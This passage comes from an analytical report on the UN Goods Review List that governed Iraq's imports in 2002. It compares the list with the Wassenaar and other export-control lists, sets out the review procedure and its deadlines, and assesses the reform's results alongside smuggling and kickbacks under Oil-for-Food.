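The change to optical fibre is the most drastic. Wassenaar covers only unusually strong fibre and certain underwater cable, so ordinary telephone cable is not on its list. The Iraq list drops the strength test and cuts the minimum length a hundredfold, to five metres. This excludes little more than short leads, so any modern telephone network would need review. In the Huawei case, Washington worried about fibre-optic cable linking air defences. Ordinary cable is hard enough to jam or intercept for that purpose,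 so a strength threshold would have been useless. But the same cable also carries civilian calls, and no technical description could separate the two uses.

For chip-making, the drafters kept Wassenaar's entries and added a broader one after them, which covers etching and deposition equipment, masks, light-sensitive coatings and machines that assemble finished chips. The new entry refers to "a minimum feature size of 1.0 micrometers", which was old technology by 2002, since Intel had sold processors of that generation since 1989. This wording is less precise than Wassenaar's, which specifies features of "0.5 µm or less". A reviewer would probably have read the new entry as 1.0 micrometre or finer, but the wording is ambiguous.

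The drafters removed the thresholds for encryption altogether. The Iraq list includes products with short keys and products that only check a user's identity or a digital signature, both of which Wassenaar left out. The drafters kept the exemptions for products on sale to the general public, banking equipment and ordinary mobile phones, so the entry mainly affected specialised systems for companies and government offices.

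The Iraq list also narrows some of Wassenaar's exemptions. Wassenaar exempts low-power radios from its controls on spread-spectrum equipment, which spreads a signal over a wide range of frequencies, and exempts civilian mobile networks in general from part of those controls. The Iraq list drops the exemption for low-power radios and replaces the one for mobile networks with eight named mobile telephone standards, including GSM. Suppliers could easily tell whether the exemption covered the networks of the 1990s, but the third-generation networks that operators were starting to build in 2001 and 2002 used newer standards that are not among the eight. The list's general note on technology also omits Wassenaar's statement that controls do not apply to information in the public domain, so, on its face, some published technical literature might have needed review.

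The Campaign does not identify who wrote the additions, but their spelling offers a clue. The Wassenaar text uses "programme", "vapour" and "optimised", while the added entry on chip-making has "program", "vapor" and "optimized", and the new fibre entry switches from "fibre" to "fibers" partway through. The American spellings are consistent with the American additions that Lavrov complained about in 2001, and suggest that the drafters pasted them in without much editing. His complaint that they were too loose looks fair for some entries. One covers equipment for detecting radiation but sets no threshold, so on its face it would include a simple Geiger counter.

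The Iraq list also loosens some controls by adding a general exemption for medical equipment, which the general notes to the Wassenaar Arrangement list do not have. A hospital scanner containing listed electronics could avoid review if its maker had designed it for medical use and its other listed parts all came from Section E. A scanner with a listed corrosion-resistant valve would not qualify. The limit on computers is the same as in the Wassenaar list (a later section explains how the Iraq list measured their speed).

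### Overlaps between the sections

The drafters put the source lists side by side without merging them, so some goods appear more than once under different tests. For example, the nuclear section covers carbon fibre that reaches a certain stiffness or a certain strength. The conventional section uses the same two figures but requires the fibre to exceed both. Any fibre that meets the conventional test already meets the nuclear one, so the conventional entry covers no additional carbon fibre.

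Other overlaps mattered because the sections set different rules for the same material. Maraging steel is a very strong alloy used in rocket casings and in centrifuges for enriching uranium. The missile section required a review for thin sheets of this steel with a strength of 1,500 megapascals or more, while the nuclear section banned the steel at 2,050 megapascals or more, except in small pieces. A supplier offering large sheets of the stronger grade who checked only the missile section would have expected a review, even though the steel was banned.

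Valves appear in at least three sections, with a different test in each: corrosion resistance for chemical plants, flow and pressure for missiles, and a type of seal for nuclear plants. Separate tests are reasonable because a valve can be dangerous in three different ways, but a supplier had to check a valve against every test to be sure it was unlisted.

### Was borrowing a good idea?

Borrowing existing entries saved time, because writing technical definitions for several hundred kinds of product takes years and the Council had only a few months at a time. The borrowed entries also came with units, test methods and exemptions that exporters had already used. Wassenaar's fibre entry, for instance, specifies how hard to pull the fibre when testing it, how fast to run it through the machine and at what temperature. The vaguest entries in the conventional section are among those added to the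 borrowed ones.

Borrowing from existing lists also left less room for political dispute. The United States, Britain, France and Russia all belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement and had agreed by December 2000 that these goods should be controlled, so Russia would have found it hard to argue that they were harmless when sold to Iraq. Only the items added by the United States lacked this prior agreement.

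Reusing the Wassenaar text also helped the people who would have to use the list, because licensing officers and exporters' compliance staff in Wassenaar countries already sorted goods with it. The European Union and the United States both base their own numbering on it, so a German firm that knew its machine as 3B001 could go straight to entry 3.B.1. But keeping the numbers while changing the contents invited mistakes. An exporter who knew that ordinary optical cable was free of controls at home could easily assume the same for Iraq, because the entry has the same number, 5.A.1.c, and begins with similar words.

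A more serious objection is that Wassenaar's members set its thresholds for another purpose. They want to keep advanced military technology from spreading, but they also want to sell whatever falls below the line, and they tend to raise a threshold once a product becomes widely available. The list therefore covers goods near the technical frontier. Iraq's forces in 2002 were far behind that frontier and could gain from ordinary equipment. This is a good argument for some of the tightening, even if the drafters went too far. It applies much less to the chemical section, because the Australia Group was formed largely in response to Iraq.

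Listing a product also had different consequences in the two systems. Each Wassenaar member decides for itself whether to license the sale of a listed product, and members routinely approve many such sales, so an overly broad entry means some extra paperwork for an exporter. In the Iraqi system, the same entry sent the product to a committee on which a single government could block the sale. Critics therefore had reason to fear that entries copied from the Wassenaar list would be applied more strictly. The Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq reported that some UN diplomats were already calling the new list the "Goods Rejection List". It also noted in July 2002 that no expert had yet published an assessment of how strict the contents were.

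Wassenaar had 33 members in 2002, when the UN had 189. Eight of the fifteen governments that voted for resolution 1409 did not belong, including China and Syria. Non-members had taken no part in writing the longest section of a list that now governed their exporters, and many had no officials trained to use it. This was a problem of fairness and competence more than of law, since each state had accepted the Council's authority over Iraq's trade. The new procedure helped because UNMOVIC and the IAEA classified the goods. A supplier in Amman or Cairo therefore did not need to master 300 pages, but one who could not tell in advance that a product was listed was more likely to submit an incomplete description and have to wait.

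Finally, a copied list falls behind its source. The supplier groups revise their lists regularly, but the Iraq list could change only when the Council agreed. The first gap appeared within weeks, in June 2002, when the Australia Group lowered its threshold for fermenters from 100 litres to 20. The Iraq list's threshold was 50 litres, so it was now more permissive than the rules that many suppliers' governments applied to other countries.

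## Taking an application through review, step by step

The Goods Review List determined which goods needed a decision from the 661 Committee, while the procedures attached to resolution 1409 set out who examined an application, in what order and how quickly. If nobody asked for more information, a supplier could expect an answer within 20 working days on unlisted goods and within 40 on a listed item. If the inspectors or the Committee missed a deadline, the goods counted as approved. But any reviewer, including a single Committee member, could suspend the deadline by asking the supplier for more information.

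### Filing and registration

As before, a supplier's government filed the application through its mission in New York. UN agencies filed their own. The procedures set no limit on how long a mission could take to file. Each application had to include the contract and "complete technical specifications", according to the text in the United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (2002). The mission also had to state, if it knew, whether any of the goods were on the list.

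According to the United Nations' *Minimizing Delays in Contract Approval*, the supplier also had to fill in a standard information sheet for 25 kinds of goods, including valves, pumps, steels, computers and vaccines. For many of these goods, the list's tests depended on details that an ordinary invoice leaves out, such as the alloy of a valve.

The UN Office of the Iraq Programme (OIP) had 10 working days to review the application and register it, which meant giving it a reference number. OIP's *Reasons why an application may not be registered* lists 28 grounds for sending an application back and notes that there could be others. Some were serious, such as a missing contract or missing technical specifications. Others were clerical, such as documents printed on both sides or the lack of a spreadsheet of the goods on diskette.

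On the day of the vote, Syria's ambassador, Mikhail Wehbe, complained that his country's proposals to spare exporters bureaucracy and extra costs had been deadlocked. The forms partly support his concern, but much of the paperwork was unavoidable once the UN reviewed single items instead of whole contracts. The inspectors had to classify every line, so a supplier could no longer write "spare parts, one set". OIP wanted a list of every part in the set and every item in a tool kit.

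After registration, OIP's own experts checked the application again before sending it to the inspectors. The procedures set no separate deadline for this check, but in practice this caused little delay. *The Humanitarian Programme in Iraq Pursuant to Security Council Resolution 986 (1995)* (2002), by the UN Office of the Iraq Programme, gives an average of 1.4 working days for registration and 3 for the check.

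### Classification by the inspectors

UNMOVIC and the IAEA had 10 working days after receiving an application to review it. The IAEA checked for nuclear-related goods, whether listed in Section D or banned outright by resolution 687, and UNMOVIC checked the application against the other sections of the list. At this stage the inspectors only had to decide whether each product was unlisted, listed or military. They did not consider whether Iraq needed the goods or was likely to misuse them.

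An unlisted product needed no further decision. OIP informed Iraq's government and the supplier's mission, and could issue an approval letter.

If a product was listed, OIP sent the supplier a notice. The supplier had 10 working days to reply before the item went to the 661 Committee.

If the inspectors found that a product was military, they had to explain the finding in writing, and the product could not go to the Committee. If the supplier neither removed the item nor won a reconsideration, OIP returned the whole application, according to the United Nations' *Reconsideration procedures for GRL/687 item(s)*, so one banned item could block an entire contract.

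### The supplier's reply

The notice about a listed item came with a form offering four choices. The supplier could:

- ask the inspectors to reconsider, in which case they had another 10 working days and their second answer was final;
- delete or replace the item, by sending an amendment signed by both parties within a further 30 days;
- send the item to the Committee at once;
- send it to the Committee with a UN assessment of what approval or refusal would mean, which could take up to 30 days to prepare.

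Under the Security Council's text, every listed item had to wait the full 10 working days allowed for a supplier's reply, but a form from the UN Office of the Iraq Programme (OIP) let suppliers skip any remaining days. Suppliers replied by fax, with a copy to their mission, according to OIP's *Reconsideration Procedures*.

A request for reconsideration had to include technical information that was not in the original application. A supplier could use it to correct a poor description of a product, but not simply to object that the list was too strict. The May 2002 text did not prevent the same experts from reviewing their own finding. In the December 2002 version, in the UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Compendium of Procedures for the Processing of Applications*, UNMOVIC and the IAEA "appoint experts" for the task, a change that may have been meant to address this.

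A supplier could challenge a finding that its product was on the list, but the procedures provided no way to challenge a finding that it was not. Committee members could ask for copies of applications, but received them only after approval and "for information purposes only". A member who thought the inspectors had missed something could complain but could not stop the sale.

Resolution 1409 authorised states to permit sales to Iraq but did not oblige them to, so a government could still refuse its own company an export licence. The United States could block American goods this way, but not Russian or Chinese goods, which had accounted for many of its holds.

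### The Committee's decision and the petition

The Committee had 10 working days to decide on a listed item. It could approve the item, approve it with conditions, refuse it or ask for more information. If the Committee did nothing, the item counted as approved.

The Committee made these decisions "under existing procedures", which presumably meant that one member's objection was still enough for a refusal. The UN Office of the Iraq Programme's glossary supports this reading, since it describes "the relevant Committee member", not the whole Committee, as reviewing a supplier's petition after a refusal. The reform therefore greatly reduced the number of goods that one government could block, but kept that government's power over the rest.

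The usual condition was end-use verification, in which UN staff in Iraq checked after delivery that the goods were being used as approved. A supplier had to confirm that it accepted the Committee's conditions. If the supplier did not reply, its item became inactive.

If the Committee refused an item, it had to explain why to the mission. The mission then had 30 working days to petition for a second decision, again based on new information. The Committee had five working days to answer, and its answer was final.

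The procedures contain no rule for a missed deadline at this stage. In OIP's glossary, an item counts as rejected if the petition "failed to result in approval", so the refusal apparently stood if no answer came. The supplier could still start again with a new or amended contract, provided it attached the old application.

### The deadlines together

| Step | Who had to act | Time limit | If the limit passed |
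|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | OIP | 10 working days | No rule |
| Classification | UNMOVIC and the IAEA | 10 working days | Approved |
| Reply to the notice of a listed item | Supplier | 10 working days | Item goes to the 661 Committee |
| Reconsideration | UNMOVIC and the IAEA | 10 working days | Approved |
| Decision on a listed item | 661 Committee | 10 working days | Approved |
| Review of the answer to a Committee question | 661 Committee | 20 working days | Approved |
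| Petition after a refusal | Supplier's mission | 30 working days | Refusal stands |
| Decision on the petition | 661 Committee | 5 working days | No rule |
| Answer to a reviewer's question | Supplier | 90 days, then 90 more | Inactive, then lapsed |

An unlisted product could spend 20 working days, or four weeks, in review: 10 at registration and 10 with the inspectors. For a listed product, the supplier's 10 days to reply and the Committee's 10 days to decide bring the total to 40. An unsuccessful request for reconsideration added 10 more. If the Committee then refused the item, a last-minute petition and the answer to it could add another 35, bringing the total to 85 working days, or about four months. These totals leave out OIP's second check and the optional UN assessment.

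A supplier had 90 days to answer a question from OIP, the inspectors or the Committee. If it missed this deadline, the application, or the listed item if the question came from the Committee, became "supplier-inactive", and the UN did no more work on it until the answer arrived. After another 90 days without an answer, it lapsed, and the supplier had to file a new application.

### One contract for a water plant

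Suppose a supplier sells Iraq equipment for a water treatment plant for $900,000. The contract has three lines.

| Product | Price | How it compares with the list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ordinary diesel generators | $800,000 | They match no entry | Unlisted |
| 60 stainless steel valves, 50 mm | $60,000 | Wide enough, but with only about 10 per cent nickel | Unlisted |
| 20 Monel valves, 25 mm | $40,000 | Wider than 12.5 mm and about 65 per cent nickel | Listed |

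Both kinds of valve exceed the minimum width in entry C.10.4.4, so the result depends on the metal. The UN Security Council's list counts an alloy as corrosion-resistant if it has more than 40 per cent nickel, and it gives Monel as an example. (The example assumes that neither kind matches the missile or nuclear entries for valves.)

The inspectors finish by working day 20 at the latest. The generators and steel valves, worth $860,000, count as approved. Under the old rules, a hold over the Monel valves would have stopped the generators too.

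Before the $860,000 worth of goods can ship, the supplier and the Iraqi buyer must agree in writing to split the contract and reduce the price, in this case by $40,000. OIP can then issue an approval letter that marks each line as approved by OIP, approved by the Committee or not approved. The supplier can take this letter at once or wait for the decision on the remaining valves.

No supplier had chosen to split a contract by November 2002, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (2002). Few applications had contained listed items by then, so suppliers had had little opportunity. Splitting also suits some contracts better than others. A buyer of trucks and school desks can use the desks while it waits for the trucks. A water plant that needs the Monel valves to add chlorine may not be able to supply safe water without them, even if it has the generators.

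Replacing the Monel valves with PVC ones might work. Waterworks often use PVC valves for chlorine dissolved in water, and the list does not count PVC as a corrosion-resistant material. The supplier would have 10 working days to tell OIP that it planned an amendment, then 30 days to send one signed by the buyer. Asking for reconsideration instead would be pointless, because the list names the alloy.

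If the valves must be made of Monel, the item goes to the Committee, which must decide by working day 40. The supplier's best argument is a detailed account of the end use, such as the name of the plant, the pipes the valves are for and why the plant needs 20 of them. The Committee might then approve the valves on condition that UN staff later check that they are in place, although a single visit would prove little about where the valves were a month later.

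Partial approval helped only once the inspectors had finished classifying the goods, so poor paperwork could delay the whole contract. Suppose the supplier forgets to name the alloy of the steel valves, and the inspectors ask for it. OIP recorded an unanswered question as a status of the whole application, so the generators would apparently wait too.

### The reasoning behind the design

The procedures separated technical questions from political ones. An inspector could check on a data sheet whether a valve contained 40 per cent nickel, but whether Iraq should have the valve depended on how much risk governments would accept. The inspectors could not refuse a listed item, and the Committee could not add an item to the list during a review. The procedures called for experts from "the broadest possible geographical base" so that all sides would more readily accept the inspectors' findings.

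In practice, the roles of inspectors and governments were not fully separate. Some entries on the list were so vague that inspectors had to use their judgement to classify a product, and in doing so they decided whether governments had any say in the application.

The old rules had also allowed approval by default, but they set no deadline for lifting a hold. Under the new procedures, a Committee member who asked a question had to act within 20 working days of the answer, or the item was approved. John Wolf, the chief US negotiator, told the Washington File that the aim was to keep the UN and the Committee from delaying contracts through inaction.

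If UNMOVIC's experts had fallen two weeks behind, a listed item could have gone to Iraq without anyone having examined it. In the autumn of 2002 the inspectors took 3.8 working days on average, so this probably happened rarely, if ever. They could also easily stop the clock by sending the supplier a question, which counted as action.

The duty to explain refusals made the appeals workable, because both reconsideration and the petition required new information, which a supplier could hardly provide without knowing what had worried the reviewer. But the procedures did not specify how detailed an explanation had to be, so a member could satisfy the rule with a sentence about possible military use.

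The UN assessment was meant to show the Committee both the humanitarian need for an item and its military risk. OIP and the inspectors had to cover the humanitarian, economic and security effects of approving or refusing the item, whether the rest of the contract would still work without it, and the risk that Iraq would divert it to military use. The November 2001 procedures, published with resolution 1382, required an assessment of the diversion risk before every Committee decision, but the May 2002 version required one only if the supplier's mission or UN agency asked for it.

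Making the assessment optional saved up to 30 days on simple applications, but it let suppliers request one when they had a good humanitarian case and avoid one when their buyer was doubtful. The Committee was therefore likely to lack an assessment when it most needed one. UNMOVIC's inspectors also had no access to Iraq until late November 2002, so for the first six months they could judge the risk of diversion only from outside the country.

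### How questions could bring back delay

A Committee member could no longer hold a contract indefinitely without giving a reason, but it could ask for information about a listed item. According to OIP's glossary, the answer went back to the member who had asked, which then had up to 20 working days to act. The procedures did not limit the number of questions or require them to be relevant. Asking a second question on the twentieth day would presumably have counted as action and could have restarted the cycle.

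Asking questions was still a weaker tool than the old hold. It affected only the listed item, and the member had to think of a question and then deal with the answer. A government that wanted to stop an item could refuse it, so questions would mainly have suited a government that wanted delay without a refusal on record.

Questions from the inspectors probably mattered more, because the inspectors reviewed nearly every application. After each answer, they had a new period of 10 working days. If the inspectors and a Committee member each asked one question on the last permitted day, the longest possible review for a listed item would grow from 40 working days to 70, not counting the supplier's reply time. By the end of October 2002, more than a third of the applications the inspectors had reviewed were waiting for answers from suppliers.

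Many of these questions were legitimate, since an inspector cannot classify a valve without knowing what it is made of. But they were harder for trading companies to answer than for manufacturers. A manufacturer could send a data sheet the same day, while a trading company reselling someone else's pumps had to get one from the factory. If it couldn't, its application eventually lapsed.

Suppliers also had commercial reasons to be careful about what they sent. Detailed specifications can reveal trade secrets, and Committee members could request copies of approved applications, which might include applications from their own companies' competitors. In its *Guidelines to complete applications/contracts to export goods to Iraq*, the UN Office of the Iraq Programme promised to restrict access to technical information, and in December 2002 the Council added a rule making all such information confidential.

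Approval did not guarantee shipment. OIP issued an approval letter only if the escrow account had enough money for the contract, and Iraq's central bank then had to request a letter of credit for the supplier. The review deadlines did not apply to these steps.

### Re-sorting the contracts already on hold

The new procedures also had to deal with the applications already on hold. Paragraph 18 told OIP to divide them into two categories.

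Category A was for contracts with goods on the 1051 lists. UNMOVIC normally judged whether a contract belonged there, but for contracts that the UN had processed before UNMOVIC's creation in December 1999, the assessment of a single Committee member was enough. OIP returned category A contracts to the missions, with the objecting governments' comments where possible, and a supplier who still wanted the sale had to file a new application.

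Category B covered all the other held contracts. OIP sent these to the inspectors itself, so suppliers did not have to reapply. OIP had 60 days from the adoption of resolution 1409 to start and another 60 to finish.

The contracts were presumably split because most of those in category A would contain listed items and need better documents. But a category A supplier that had already waited three years for a decision now had to find its old buyer, confirm the deal and fill in the new forms. Some contracts may also have been put in category A by mistake, since a Committee member's assessment from 1998 was not necessarily more reliable than its other objections.

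The first results from category B came in July 2002. The inspectors found no listed items in a batch of held contracts worth just over $7 million, and the contracts were approved automatically, according to UN News' *Over $7 million in humanitarian contracts for Iraq approved* (2002). OIP predicted that the new procedures would clear the remaining holds within months.

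## What the review approved, delayed and missed

In the first four months, the inspectors found items on the Goods Review List in only about 3 per cent of the applications they reviewed. Most new contracts moved quickly, but those that Committee members had already put on hold were slower, and by the end of October 2002 most of these were waiting for their suppliers to act. The inspectors checked only what a product was and had no say over its price. They never saw the goods that Iraq bought without telling the UN.

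### The first four months

The fullest figures come from a report that Secretary-General Kofi Annan sent to the Council in November 2002. By 31 October, OIP had processed 4,070 applications worth $9.73 billion. This total includes new applications, those that suppliers had filed before 1 July, and old holds that OIP had put back into the system. Going by the percentages in the report, the inspectors had reviewed about 3,270 applications, worth about $7 billion.

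Reviewers found listed items in 108 applications worth $323 million, or 3.3 per cent by number and 4.6 per cent by value. The $323 million covers whole contracts, so the listed items cost less. Most of these items were heavy vehicles, which had been a late point of dispute between Washington and Moscow. The others included veterinary vaccines, corrosion-resistant pumps, respirators, and testing and control equipment.

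Of the 108 applications, 83 had previously been put on hold. The other 25 made up less than 2 per cent of the roughly 1,400 applications that no Committee member had held.

The diplomats who nicknamed the document the "Goods Rejection List" seem to have overestimated how many contracts it would affect. Annan recommended that the approval of listed items "should continue", which implies that the Committee was approving some. He gave no count of approvals and refusals, so it is harder to judge whether the Committee rejected many of them.

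The 3.3 per cent is also probably too low. The 3,270 applications include more than a thousand that the inspectors could not yet classify because they were waiting for specifications. About one in ten of the old holds they had settled contained a listed item. At that rate, the unclassified applications would have added another hundred. Iraqi buyers also had good reason not to apply for products they knew were on the list.

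The inspectors had to set up this operation quickly. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (2002), the agency assessed over 800 applications between 14 May and 15 July, or about 18 per working day. UNMOVIC's *Tenth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002) describes how it hired extra experts and set up a secure data link to the IAEA in Vienna. By late November the two bodies had reviewed some 2,000 old holds as well as the daily applications. UNMOVIC then had 73 professional staff at headquarters, according to its *Eleventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002), and they were also preparing to restart inspections in Iraq.

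They still met their deadlines comfortably, though that is no guarantee that they classified everything correctly.

To spare the inspectors the easiest cases, OIP sent the Committee a list on 11 September of 5,991 basic items in 12 categories that OIP could approve by itself. The Committee accepted 5,888 of them on 28 October and left the other 103 with the inspectors. This "blue list" came too late to affect the figures above. An application qualified only if everything in it was on the list, including any goods the supplier was giving away free. Otherwise, it went to the ordinary queue.

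### Where the old holds went

Members of the Committee had 2,202 contracts on hold when the new procedures started. Four months later, they had fared as follows.

| Position on 31 October 2002 | Contracts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No listed items found; approved by OIP | 760 | Just over $1 billion |
| Listed item found | 83 | At most $0.3 billion |
| Waiting for information from the supplier | 1,006 | $3.33 billion |
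| Not reassessed, apparently because OIP had returned them to the missions | About 355 | About $0.7 billion |

(The last row is the difference between the 2,202 holds and the 1,847 that the inspectors had reassessed. The rows add up to two more than the total, so the categories probably overlap slightly.)

The 760 approvals are the best evidence that Committee members had put too many contracts on hold. The approved goods included medicines, laboratory supplies, water-treatment equipment, generators and pumps. Of the held contracts that the inspectors had decided on, 90 per cent contained nothing on the Goods Review List, which the United States had helped to write.

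That figure needs some caution because simple contracts are the quickest to settle, so the remaining ones may have contained more listed goods. Some holds also had nothing to do with the product. In *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme*, the report of an independent inquiry that Annan had appointed, Volcker, Goldstone and Pieth (2005) found that the United States held some contracts because it suspected Iraqi front companies or needed more time to read long documents.

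The inspectors had approved only about a fifth, by value, of the contracts previously on hold. Three-quarters, worth some $4 billion, were now waiting for the supplier to answer a question or file again. The contracts waiting for information averaged about $3.3 million, compared with $1.3 million for those approved.

To some extent, the UN had just given the same delay a new name, since many holds under the old rules were also requests for information. A hospital waiting for a generator would not have noticed the difference. But a supplier could now get its contract moving by answering a specific question, which gave the inspectors a new deadline, whereas under the old rules even a perfect answer had guaranteed nothing.

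Annan thought it was too early to judge, writing that the UN could draw accurate conclusions only three to six months after the inspectors had sent their questions. If a supplier didn't reply within 180 days, its application lapsed, so the applications for most of these contracts would have lapsed between January and April 2003, shortly before or after the invasion began.

The reform removed most of the delay for new contracts. Fewer applications were also stuck at OIP, which had made its registration requirements more precise and was reminding suppliers that their applications could lapse. Most of the applications waiting for answers were holds from before the reform. For these, the reform mainly shifted the delay to suppliers, some of whom had probably given up on the sale long before.

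No supplier had yet opted for partial approval, so a single truck on the Goods Review List still delayed everything else in its contract. The Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq had warned in July that the loss of one item could wreck an entire project.

### Approved goods that Iraq could not pay for

As of 31 October 2002, the UN had approved 1,552 contracts, worth $2.98 billion, that the escrow account had no money to fund. This was almost three times the value of the previously held contracts that the inspectors had released. Electricity equipment accounted for $560 million of the unfunded total, agriculture for $539 million and health for $309 million. The total had risen from $1.6 billion in April, while the backlog of contracts awaiting approval had shrunk.

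The immediate cause was a collapse in oil sales. Iraq had exported over 2 million barrels a day through the programme in 2000, but in the months before Annan's report it exported fewer than 1 million. The Iraqi government had budgeted more than $5 billion for civilian goods in the six months to late November 2002, but OIP expected to have only about $3.5 billion.

Iraq's government was partly to blame. Earlier in 2002 it had stopped oil exports for 30 days in protest, which cost the programme over $1.2 billion. OIP repeatedly advised it to cut its spending plans to match its income, but it kept raising them, mostly for sectors that already had enough money. Traders were also nervous about a possible war.

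The Committee's method of pricing oil also contributed to the low oil exports. Iraq could collect its secret surcharge from oil buyers because the official price was below the market price. From October 2001, the United States and Britain withheld agreement on the price until after the oil had been delivered, so buyers could no longer count on a margin from which to pay Iraq. According to GAO's *Lessons Learned from Oil for Food Program Indicate the Need to Strengthen* (2006), this curbed the surcharges. But Annan named the pricing dispute among the reasons for the low exports, which left less money for pumps and medicines.

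The Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq argued in July 2002 that money mattered more than procedure. Iraq needed enormous investment in its power stations and waterworks. An oil-rich country would normally borrow against future revenue to pay for this, but the sanctions prevented Iraq from doing so. Iraq had also paid $14.8 billion in war reparations by April 2002, only about $5 billion less than the value of the goods it had received.

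The unfunded contracts suggest that the Campaign was right on the main point, though it gave less weight to the Iraqi government's part in the shortage. It also observed that ordinary consumer goods already crossed Iraq's borders freely, so faster approvals would mainly help with heavy equipment, which is hard to smuggle. This also seems right, and it makes the shortage of money for electricity equipment more serious.

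Jack Straw, the British Foreign Secretary, had said that the reform would leave Baghdad "with no excuses for the suffering of the Iraqi people". The Campaign also feared that if the public in Britain and America believed this, the pressure for more useful changes would disappear.

Any direct effect of the list on Iraqis' welfare is hard to find. Annan reported that the share of underweight children in central and southern Iraq had fallen from 23 per cent in 1996 to 10 per cent in 2002, but nearly all of that decline happened under the old rules. He also reported that hospitals were short of laboratory reagents and of drugs used before anaesthesia because of Committee members' dual-use concerns. Atropine, for instance, is commonly used in operating theatres but is also an antidote to nerve gas.

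### Goods that never reached the inspectors

The most serious known violation in this period did not involve the list. In December 2002 Iraq declared that it had imported a large number of engines from surface-to-air missiles and was adapting them for surface-to-surface missiles. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth Quarterly Report of the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2003) describes the import as a breach of the arms embargo. With help from a panel of experts from six countries, UNMOVIC concluded that one of the missiles, the Al Samoud 2, could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres, and ordered Iraq to destroy it.

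Better technical descriptions would not have stopped this purchase, because missile engines were banned military goods and no supplier would have described them on an application to the UN.

The Iraq Survey Group later collected many other cases, some of which fall within the life of the list:

- A Turkish firm began supplying Iraq's government with atropine auto-injectors, which soldiers use against nerve gas, in August 2002.
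- A Jordanian trading company with Iraqi links tried to buy a DNA synthesiser, a listed item, from a company based in Germany between August 2002 and February 2003.
- In January 2003 an Indian firm offered a state drug company in Iraq ten tonnes of ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic that treats anthrax and that the Council had just added to the list.

The Group could not say whether any of these deals broke the sanctions, because it did not know the full specifications of the dual-use goods or whether the UN had approved them. Several of the cases never got beyond a price enquiry. They still show that Iraqi buyers were seeking listed goods and often worked through middlemen in neighbouring countries. In an earlier case, an Indian company sent chemical equipment overland through Syria and Jordan, using false cargo documents and bribes to avoid customs inspections.

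According to GAO, the UN's agents at the border compared arriving goods with the UN's approval letters and examined 7 to 10 per cent of them. The agents had no duty to seize prohibited goods or to inspect anything that a driver chose not to present. A truck carrying a listed item outside the programme could therefore pass through the same border post as an approved shipment.

Iraq had plenty of money for such purchases. GAO estimated that Iraq earned between $5.7 billion and $8.4 billion from oil smuggling during the programme. The Volcker inquiry put the figure at $10.99 billion, according to a summary on ReliefWeb, compared with $1.8 billion in illicit income from the programme itself. The Council should have expected the smuggling, since it had dropped border controls from the reform in 2001. GAO had pointed out in May 2002 that the new agreement contained nothing to deter smuggling or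 bring the weapons inspectors back.

Better records might have helped a little. Exporting countries were still notifying the inspectors of dual-use sales under resolution 1051, but in September 2002 UNMOVIC reported that Iraq had not supplied its matching declarations. Without them, the inspectors could not compare what sellers said they had shipped with what Iraq said it had received. In October Iraq handed over its overdue declarations of the dual-use equipment it held.

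### Prices and kickbacks

Iraq also took money from contracts that went through the review. Suppose a pump was worth $100,000. The Iraqi buyer would ask the supplier to price it at $110,000 in the contract. The UN approved the contract and paid the $110,000 from the escrow account, and the supplier passed $10,000 back to Iraq's government, often as a fee for "after-sales service" or inland transport. The pump was as described, so the inspectors had no reason to object.

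In August 2000, Iraq's vice-president told ministries to inflate prices. Using ministry records that investigators obtained after the war, Volcker and colleagues concluded that nearly all of the more than 10,000 contracts signed in the later phases of the programme, from mid-2000, included some kind of kickback. According to the Indian magazine Frontline, the inquiry's final count was 2,253 companies out of 3,614, which paid a total of $1.55 billion in kickbacks. GAO's estimates range from about $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion.

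OIP was supposed to check prices, but its customs experts were poorly equipped to do so. In the second half of 2000 alone, they faced contracts with nearly 185,000 separate items. Farid Zarif, the head of the contracts division, admitted in March 2001 that they were "not actually experts in international commodities markets". Benon Sevan, who ran OIP, suggested hiring one or two such experts. OIP had the money, but he never hired staff with the necessary expertise. Instead, OIP asked an expert on dual-use goods to build a database of normal prices. There is no sign that the database exposed the kickbacks.

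The experts often judged a price by comparing it with earlier approved contracts. Once nearly every contract included a kickback, an inflated price would have looked normal. When the experts queried a price, they accepted any answer that sounded credible, such as a rise in the cost of steel, without checking it. An OIP officer conceded to the inquiry that the office could have rejected a contract for 100 pencils at $10,000. But a ten per cent markup on a custom-built pump was much harder to spot.

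Resolution 1409 slightly weakened the checks on suspicious prices and fees. Britain had often placed a hold on a contract with a suspicious price or an after-sales fee, but now no Committee member could do so for unlisted goods. OIP sometimes sent suspicious contracts to the Committee even when it could approve them itself, but it was not required to.

An OIP official told GAO that the office had found specific price problems in about 70 of some 30,000 contracts. OIP approved more than half of the 70 itself, under powers the Council had given it in 1999 and 2002. An OIP official gave the Volcker inquiry the same figure but said that the 70 had gone to the Committee. Both accounts put the number far below the more than 10,000 contracts that involved kickbacks.

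The reform took away a safeguard that governments had hardly used, so keeping the Committee involved would probably not have helped much. GAO found that few holds were based on price alone. In March 2001 the Americans proposed some modest steps, such as a letter reminding governments that kickbacks were illegal and a warning in every approval letter. Volcker and colleagues found that the Committee discussed them briefly and adopted none.

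The inflated prices also mattered for weapons control, because each kickback moved money out of the escrow account, and Iraq could spend that money on goods that no inspector would review. An American delegate made this argument to the Committee in April 2001. The reform that the Council adopted a year later did not change the price checks.

### Who bought the goods, and what happened to them

The inspectors classified goods without regard to who was buying or selling them, so a pump got the same classification whether the buyer was a waterworks or a front for the military. The United States had used holds to keep out companies it believed were breaking the sanctions, but after May 2002 it could do this only for listed items. An OIP official told the Volcker inquiry that a member could still object in principle after a contract had gone through, to prevent a similar one in future, but the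 first shipment would already be on its way.

End-use verification was meant to deal with the same problem after delivery. Annan argued that the list would make verification more effective, because the UN's observers in Iraq would have fewer items to follow and could check each one more thoroughly. His argument is reasonable, given that there were 108 applications to track instead of thousands.

The observers were in a weak position, however. GAO found that Iraq's government had used its control over distribution to restrict their work. At first the observers sent their raw findings to a programme office in New York, whose staff often found discrepancies between these and the finished reports. That important check ended after 2000, when a new UN coordinator in Baghdad arranged for the observers to report only to him. In February 2002, three months before the Council adopted the list, a member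 of the New York office warned that headquarters could verify what it heard from the field only by asking the field again.

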